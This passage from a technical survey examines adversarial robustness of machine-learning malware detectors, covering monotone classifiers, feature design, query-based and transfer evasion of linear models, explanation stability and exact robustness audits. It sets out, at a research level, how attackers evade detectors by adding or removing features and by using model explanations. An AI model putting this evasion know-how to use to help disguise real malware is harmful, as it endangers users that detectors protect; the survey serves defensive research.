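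Fleshman and colleagues applied the same constraint to MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.4%, while the share of malicious files that evaded it fell from 95.4% to 0.6%. The constraint should have prevented the remaining evasions too, but MalConv fills unused space at the end of each input with a special padding value, and the trained network counted this padding as slight evidence of malice. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and removed that evidence. A monotone classifier therefore protects against added content only if adding content never lowers the value of any feature.

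Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, also started with a fully constrained network, then tried to recover accuracy by loosening the constraints, which gives up the guarantee.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a monotone detector from boosted trees and redesigned the features to suit it. They examined 13 categories of features from Windows programs and asked which ones an attacker could easily change in only one direction. They kept eight categories, at least in part, and adapted several features:

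- **Digital signatures.** Attackers can easily remove a trusted company's signature but can rarely obtain one. The feature therefore records that a signature is missing.
- **File operations.** A count became a series of yes-or-no features, such as whether the program opened at least 32 files. Extra operations can only switch these on.
- **Packers.** These tools hide a program's contents, and attackers can swap one for another. A single feature for the use of any packer replaced the separate features for each.

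An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false alarm rate of 0.9%, while the monotone detector caught 61.9% at 1.0%. These figures are averages over five dates, with training on earlier scans and testing on later ones. Some of this loss comes from the discarded features and some from the monotone constraint, and the comparison does not separate the two.

Incer and colleagues recovered most of the loss by flagging a program if either the monotone detector or the ordinary one flagged it. On one test date, this combination caught 73% of malware with about 1% false alarms. The monotone detector alone caught 56%, and an attacker could not hide any of that share by making the permitted changes. The other 17% depended on the ordinary detector, so an attacker might still be able to hide it.

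Microsoft deployed monotone logistic regression alongside ordinary models in its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. The monotone models detected less malware overall, but one of them protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. Some of this malware carried valid digital signatures, which attackers had obtained by impersonating registered businesses. Incer and colleagues' approach partly accounts for this by counting only signatures from a checked list of well-known companies, while Microsoft's monotone models ignore all signatures.

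### Features against models

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) separates the two conditions that the padding problem in MalConv revealed. Let φ(P) be the features of program P, and let P′ be any program the attacker can make from P with permitted edits. The first condition is that no permitted edit lowers a feature, so φ(P′) ≥ φ(P). The second is that the classifier is monotone. If both hold, P′ scores at least as high as P, so no sequence of permitted edits can make a detected program evade the detector.

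Many common features fail the first condition. For example, a byte's share of a file falls when an attacker adds other bytes, even though the original bytes are still there. Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any detector resisting the permitted edits is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. This result has limited use because the processed feature could simply be the detector's own output.

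The researchers compared two sets of features for Windows programs. EMBER is a standard set with thousands of features, and the other set has 40, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of imported functions. They chose these 40 because an attacker without the source code would struggle to lower their values. They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. The table shows the share of files that no attack could disguise, along with the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

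| Model | AUC, EMBER | Resisted, EMBER | AUC, 40 features | Resisted, 40 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.6% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 0% | 83.7% | 93.5% |
| Boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% | 76.2% | 100% |

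For five of the six models, the choice of features affected resistance to the attacks more than the choice of model did. Changing the features raised their resistance by 17.5 to 28.5 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst of the five was 10.5 points on EMBER and 1.5 on the smaller set. The sixth model, nearest neighbours, labels a file by its resemblance to stored examples. The same change took it from never resisting the attacks to resisting 93.5% of the time.

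With EMBER's features, the monotone models were no more robust than the ordinary ones, because attackers can lower many of those features by adding content. With the 40 features, the monotone models had guaranteed robustness but were much worse at separating malware from harmless files. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the ordinary random forest, whose AUC was only 1.6 points lower than with EMBER. Its 98.5% robustness is less certain than the monotone models' 100%, because the attacks were approximate and each was limited to 60 seconds. As in Zaro's study, none of the models was linear.

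Gimenez and colleagues also selected features without relying on experts, by using 1,033 altered files to discard every EMBER feature that any alteration had lowered. An ordinary random forest trained on the remaining features had an AUC of 95.2%, and no attack evaded it. This selection covers only the kinds of edits seen in the altered files, so a new kind of edit might lower one of the remaining features.

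Discarding features can waste useful evidence. For example, when an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent, the count for the first falls but the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT, a detector from the same study, learns such combinations in its first layer and passes them to a monotone network. It resisted attacks on 96.0% of files and had an AUC of 93.0%. Without the first layer, the monotone network resisted attacks on 71.5% of files and had an AUC of 87.4%.

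### Keeping the strongest evidence

Android researchers have since reduced the drawbacks of monotonicity. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trace the weakness of existing detectors to the way they combine features. Linear models and ordinary neural networks first add up the features' contributions, so harmless features can cancel malicious ones. Suppose one feature contributes 3 and an attacker adds four that contribute −1 each. The sum falls from 3 to −1, but the largest contribution is still 3.

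Their detector, MalSets, uses maxima. It belongs to multiple-instance learning, which assigns a label to a collection of items and usually treats the collection as positive if at least one item is. For MalSets, the collection is an app's list of Drebin features. A general text model converts each feature's name into numbers, and a small neural network turns these into 200 values. MalSets keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions across all the app's features, then adds up the results with positive weights. If S is the original set of features, o the added set and r the list of maxima, then

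r(S ∪ o) = max(r(S), r(o)) ≥ r(S)

so the score can never fall. Only the last step needs a constraint on its weights, and the network that interprets each feature can take any form.

Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and tested them over 30 months from July 2022. The attacker knew each model and could transplant up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps, choosing at each step the one that lowered the score most. The table compares ordinary and monotone versions by F1, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct.

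| Type of model | F1, ordinary | Evaded, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evaded, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Maximum-based (MalSets) | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% | 0% |

The attacker evaded the ordinary linear model, boosted trees and neural network every time, but never evaded any of the monotone versions. The budget of 100 fragments may hide differences in how many the attacker needed to evade each ordinary model. But for this attacker, whether evasion was possible depended on monotonicity rather than the family of model. The monotone linear model and the monotone trees also detected malware about equally well.

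The constraint reduced MalSets' F1 by about 20%, compared with 23% for the linear model, 37% for the trees and 65% for the neural network. MalSets still scored slightly higher than the unconstrained DeepDrebin. In another test, the attacker disguised every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the disguised apps entered the monthly updates. MalSets' F1 stayed at 38.4%, while ordinary Drebin's fell to zero.

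When Herzog and colleagues made only DeepDrebin's output layer non-negative, the attack still succeeded every time, because added features could lower the values that reached that layer.

Part of the remaining loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because a monotone detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the same features and some extra. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, this problem affected 32% of the malware. MalSets reduced that share to 3% because it can use the name of any feature, including ones that first appeared after training.

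### When the attacker can remove features

Monotone detectors offer no guarantee against feature removal, and Herzog and colleagues exclude it from their threat model. Yet the attack on Sec-SVM mostly removed features, and Scano and colleagues hid individual calls in working apps. An attacker who can do this can again evade a monotone linear detector with a finite number of changes, and that number depends on how much redundant malicious evidence the app contains.

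The list of permitted changes also depends on the tools available, so a feature treated as fixed may become changeable when someone writes a tool to change it. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, describe commercial products as a series of checks: known signatures, a model that inspects the file, and a model that observes the program while it runs. They attacked only the first two because they knew of no effective way to manipulate the third.

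## Why interpretable linear models stay vulnerable

Linear models remain common in security partly because people can read them. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018) note in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* that Android malware detectors often use only linear models so that analysts can see which features drove a decision. The properties that make a linear model readable also help an attacker, some more than others.

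### An explanation is also a list of changes

Drebin explains an alarm by listing the app's highest-weighted features. For the FakeInstaller app, the list begins with the sendSMS call and the permission to send messages. An attacker who can only remove features should remove them in this order.

The explanation for a single malicious app covers only features the app already has, so it doesn't show an attacker which features to add. Many attacks on Drebin add features with negative weights. These features appear in the explanations of apps that contain them, including harmless apps, so an attacker who collects explanations for many apps can learn which features to add as well as which to remove.

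A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have altered the decision, so it also shows an attacker how to evade the classifier. *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) uses the same compact changes to explain classifiers and to test their robustness. Finding such changes for a non-linear model takes a search, but for a linear model with present/absent features, the attacker only has to sort the weights.

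A linear model's ranking is also the same for every app, so the attacker can reuse it and skip any change that does not apply. For a non-linear model, the attacker has to recompute the ranking for each app. This takes more computation, but evasion does not necessarily require more changes.

### Short explanations and sparse weights

Models with few nonzero weights have shorter explanations, which are easier to read. Demontis, Russu and colleagues list interpretability, speed and memory among the reasons for preferring such sparse models. Evening out the weights hinders an attacker who wants to change few features, but it also makes the explanation longer.

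Against an attacker who changes every feature slightly, short explanations and robustness can go together. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, studied explanations that show how strongly each pixel affects a network's score. For networks with one hidden layer, they analysed a close variant of adversarial training in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited neurons and ever smaller attacks. They proved that training against L-infinity attacks then selects, from the most accurate classifiers, one that minimises the average L1 norm of the gradient plus a penalty on complexity. For a linear model, this amounts to penalising

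‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂

where α sets the strength of the second term. This penalty favours sparse weights.

Lunk and colleagues also tested much deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. Training against stronger L-infinity attacks produced more gradient entries close to zero, and even weak attacks had this effect, with little loss of accuracy. Training against L2 attacks did not make the gradients sparser. The conflict between readability and robustness therefore depends on how the attacker's changes are limited, and it remains for Drebin's present/absent features.

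Sparsity can also help before classification. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compressed inputs into combinations of features and found that classifiers lost accuracy more slowly under attack when each combination used few features.

### Additive models with curves

A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

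g(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + b

An additive model is still readable, because an analyst can plot each feature's curve and see what every value contributes. It also shares the linear model's weakness, since an attacker can find the lowest point within reach on each curve without considering the other features.

Linear and additive models are equivalent when every feature is either present or absent. Each feature's curve then has only two points, so fᵢ(1) − fᵢ(0) acts as an ordinary weight. Drebin uses features of this kind, so replacing its linear model with an additive one would change nothing.

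Curves make a difference only for features with more than two values. In *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed boosted stumps, which are additive because each tree tests only one feature. The stumps that test the same feature add up to a step function. To change as few features as possible (the L0 attack), the attacker computes how far each feature could lower the score, sorts these drops and takes the largest first. The L-infinity attack is also easy, because the attacker can move each feature independently to its best value within the limit.

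For L1 and L2, Wang and colleagues proved that the exact problem is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the steps. Suppose the score has to fall by at least 6 and the attacker has three options:

| Feature | Change needed to reach the step | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Feature A gives the largest drop per unit of change, but using it means adding B or C as well, for a total change of 7. B and C together need only 6. With many features, this becomes a knapsack problem. Wang and colleagues solve a rounded version of it, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on the total change needed for evasion.

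Curves can also help the defender because, unlike a straight line, a curve can level off, which limits how much any single feature can contribute to the score. If the largest possible drops in the score from all features add up to too little to cross the threshold, evasion is impossible.

### Would secrecy help?

Hiding the weights and showing explanations only to trusted analysts does not keep a linear classifier secret from an attacker who can submit inputs and see the labels, as Lowd and Meek showed in their work on spam filters. The attacker first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a malicious input and a harmless one. The attacker then raises one feature, which moves the point off the boundary, and measures how much a second feature must change to bring it back.

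If the weights are 4 and 3, raising the second feature by 1 adds 3 to the score, so the first must fall by 0.75 to keep the score unchanged. That number is the ratio of the weights, 3/4. The attacker needs only the ratios, because the overall scale of the weights does not affect any decision. Measuring a ratio to within a thousandth takes about ten queries if the attacker starts from an interval of length 1, so 1,000 features would take about 10,000 queries.

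*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) showed that an attacker can evade a classifier without reconstructing it. The method covers any classifier whose malicious or legitimate region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. This includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that draw a sphere around normal inputs.

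The search is simplest under L1 when the malicious region is convex. To test whether a total change of C is enough to evade the detector, the attacker changes one feature at a time by C, in each direction, which takes up to 2n queries for n features. If the detector labels any of these inputs harmless, C is enough. If it labels them all malicious, every input within a total change of C is also malicious, because the region is convex and each such input lies between the tested ones.

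The attacker then tries a smaller or larger C. If the initial upper and lower limits on the cost differ by a factor of 1,000, seven rounds bring the attacker within 10% of the minimum cost. With 100 features, this takes at most 1,400 queries. The number of queries needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features.

The same reasoning weakens the claim that curved boundaries force an attacker to change more features. Whenever the malicious region is convex and the attacker can change every feature freely, the attacker can evade the classifier at the smallest possible L1 distance by changing a single feature, whether the boundary is flat or curved.

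Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker can query any point in feature space and that the detector does not change during the attack. A malware author, however, would have to build a file for each query, and present/absent features cannot take fractional values. The result also does not cover tree ensembles or neural networks in general, because their decision regions need not be convex.

Releasing explanations makes reconstruction much faster. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that reveal the gradient at each input. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so one explanation is enough. For a network with one hidden layer, the number of explanations needed depends on the size of the network, not the number of input features. The survey *SoK* (2026) cites an experiment with a small image network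 in which either 10 gradients or 1,000 labels were enough to build a copy with 95% accuracy. Drebin's explanations reveal less than a full gradient because they cover only the most influential features present in one app.

### Why attacks transfer

An attacker may not need any queries. Even the least informed attacker in the experiments by Abaid and colleagues cut the detection rate of a copy of Drebin to 12%. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* explains when attacks planned on a surrogate work against another model. For a small change of L2 length ε, the increase in the target's loss, a measure of its error, is approximately

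ε × S × R

S is the length of the target's gradient and measures how vulnerable the target is to small changes in the input. R is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. If the gradients point in the same direction, R equals 1 and the surrogate is as useful to the attacker as the target itself. For two linear models, R depends only on their weights, so a surrogate that is well aligned with the target for one input is well aligned for all inputs.

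The surrogate's complexity also affects how well attacks transfer to the target. A complex surrogate's score can change sharply when its training data change, so an attack built on it may exploit a quirk that the target lacks. A simpler, more heavily regularised surrogate has a smoother score, and attacks built on it usually transfer better.

The experiments compared weakly and strongly regularised versions of five models, first against an attacker with full knowledge of each model. On handwritten eights and nines, the attacker could change an image by an L2 distance of 1. On Drebin's data, the attacker could add five features to each malicious app, and the false alarm rate was fixed at 0.5%. The table gives the error rate under attack for the digits and the share of malware that evaded detection for Drebin.

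| Model | Digits, weak regularisation | Digits, strong | Drebin, weak | Drebin, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 96% | 19% | 98% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 60% | 84% | 57% |
| Ridge (linear) | 100% | 83% | 99% | 34% |
| RBF-SVM | 17% | 10% | 49% | 17% |
| Neural network | 31–34% | 19–21% | 57% | 36% |

The non-linear models were generally harder to evade, but regularisation also had a large effect. On Drebin, the strongly regularised linear SVM was harder to evade than the weakly regularised RBF-SVM and both neural networks. The comparison may overstate the robustness of the non-linear models, because the gradient search can miss successful attacks on them.

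On the digits, with a distance of 2, attacks crafted on a strongly regularised linear SVM surrogate caused an average error of 69% across the targets, compared with 22% for attacks crafted on a weakly regularised one. Training the strongly regularised surrogate on a fifth of the data lowered the error only from 69% to 64%, so the attacker did not need much data.

Attacks planned on a linear model also worked against non-linear ones. With 30 features added to each app, attacks planned on the strongly regularised linear SVM evaded the strongly regularised neural network 89% of the time and the RBF-SVM 63% of the time, compared with 97% and 75% for direct attacks. Yet attacks planned on the same surrogate evaded the two ridge classifiers only 13% and 20% of the time, although ridge is linear and direct attacks on it always succeeded. Alignment therefore mattered more than whether the surrogate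 and the target were the same type of model.

Transferred attacks worked well against random forests on the digits but barely affected them on Drebin. On the digits, many of these attacks caused errors of around 50% even at a distance of 1, more than in most other targets. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel's brightness was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The paper explains that an L2 attack changes almost every pixel, whereas adding a few features on Drebin is unlikely to affect every tree. The paper did not test direct attacks on the forests, so a well-designed attack on Drebin's features might have done more damage.

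### Explanations of non-linear detectors

Explanations also show which features matter in non-linear models. Melis, Maiorca and colleagues trained a linear SVM, an RBF-SVM and a random forest on 60,000 apps from Drebin's data. They explained each decision by multiplying the gradient by the input, which leaves only features present in the app. For the forest, they explained the decisions of an RBF-SVM trained to reproduce its predictions, which agreed with the forest on more than 99% of test apps.

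All three models relied heavily on a few features. In one harmless app, for example, the permission to send messages accounted for 27% of the linear SVM's explanation and 26% of the forest's. Melis and colleagues concluded that very similar changes could evade all three models.

They did not test this conclusion with attacks. The later transfer results on Drebin support it for the RBF-SVM but not for the forest. Using an RBF-SVM to explain the forest may have hidden the sharp steps that make the two models respond differently to an attack. When two models have similar lists of influential features, an attacker knows which features to try first, but the same changes may not work on both.

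### Do even explanations indicate robustness?

If concentrated explanations reveal a weakness, models with more even explanations might be more robust. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, using an RBF-SVM and four linear models, including Sec-SVM. They used Drebin's data and a newer collection of about 130,000 apps, and attacked the models by adding features to 1,000 malicious apps. They then compared how evenly each app's explanation was spread over its features with how well the model resisted the attack.

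On Drebin's data, the correlation between robustness and the evenness of the gradient multiplied by the input was 0.80 for the RBF-SVM and between 0.47 and 0.77 for the linear models. On the newer apps, the linear models' correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.61. The plain gradient cannot be used to compare apps within a linear model, because it is the same for every app. For the RBF-SVM on the newer data, the plain gradient's evenness correlated negatively with robustness (−0.78).

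The connection between even explanations and harder evasion may be indirect. The attacker added features, while an app's explanation covers features it already has. In a linear model, most apps have nearly the same list of useful additions, so the number needed to evade detection depends mainly on the app's score. An app with many signs of malware may have both a high score and an even explanation, so evenness could predict the difficulty of evasion without causing it.

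Recent work has looked more at whether explanations stay stable under attack than at whether they spread importance evenly across features. *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) reports that models relying on a few highly variable URL features were more fragile, and that their accuracy and explanations deteriorated together. Because the attacks were bounded in the L-infinity norm, this result contrasts with the pattern in image networks, where L-infinity adversarial training makes explanations sparser.

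Rajhans and Khawarev found that accuracy and explanations can also come apart. ZOO, the attack that barely reduced XGBoost's accuracy on phishing links, still changed its explanations considerably. They measured stability with an index that compares the average change in the explanation, over all attack limits, with the change at the largest limit:

stability = 1 − (average change) / (change at the largest limit)

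If the explanation changed in proportion to the attack limit, the index would be 0.5. On the four security datasets, it ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 for random forests and from 0.06 to 0.16 for XGBoost, so most of the change occurred with small alterations. The index does not show which model's explanations changed more in absolute terms. On one dataset, the difference between the two models was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A stable or even explanation therefore does not replace measuring how much an attacker must alter a sample to evade the classifier.

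### Exact audits

For a linear model, the defender can calculate exactly the smallest number of changes that would disguise a malicious app. Sorting the weights gives this number for each malicious app in a collection, which shows what share of the malware an attacker could hide with one change, two changes and so on. The defender can repeat the audit after updating the weights or the list of permitted changes. Even a better-informed attacker cannot succeed with fewer changes without making some that the audit excluded.

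*Enhancing Robustness of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees through One-Hot Encoding and Regularization* (2023) similarly notes that robustness is often easy to evaluate when an analyst can trace each feature's effect on the output. It tries to give boosted trees some of this advantage by rewriting them in linear regression form and refitting them with an L1 or L2 penalty. The rewritten model is still non-linear in the original features, so sorting its weights would not give the evasion cost.

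Exact audits of tree ensembles are sometimes practical. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) presents VeriGB, a tool that turns a model and a robustness requirement into a logical formula. A solver then either proves that the model meets the requirement or finds an input that violates it. VeriGB handled accurate models with hundreds of trees on three public datasets. But Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search on their hardened model had not finished after a day, and a defender cannot always know in advance whether a search will finish.

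*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) studies ensembles whose trees are restricted to make verification easier, but proves that verifying them remains NP-hard for L0, L1 and L2 attackers. Its algorithms for these cases solve a knapsack problem, which can be quick when the numbers involved are small.

VeriGB's tests also showed that a boosted model's confidence was a poor guide to its robustness. By contrast, in a linear model whose features the attacker can change freely, the smallest L1, L2 or L-infinity change that evades detection is proportional to the score's distance from the threshold. An analyst can therefore tell from the scores alone which flagged apps could evade detection most easily. Knowing this does not make the model less vulnerable, and the scores reflect only changes to the feature list, not the effort of editing a real app.
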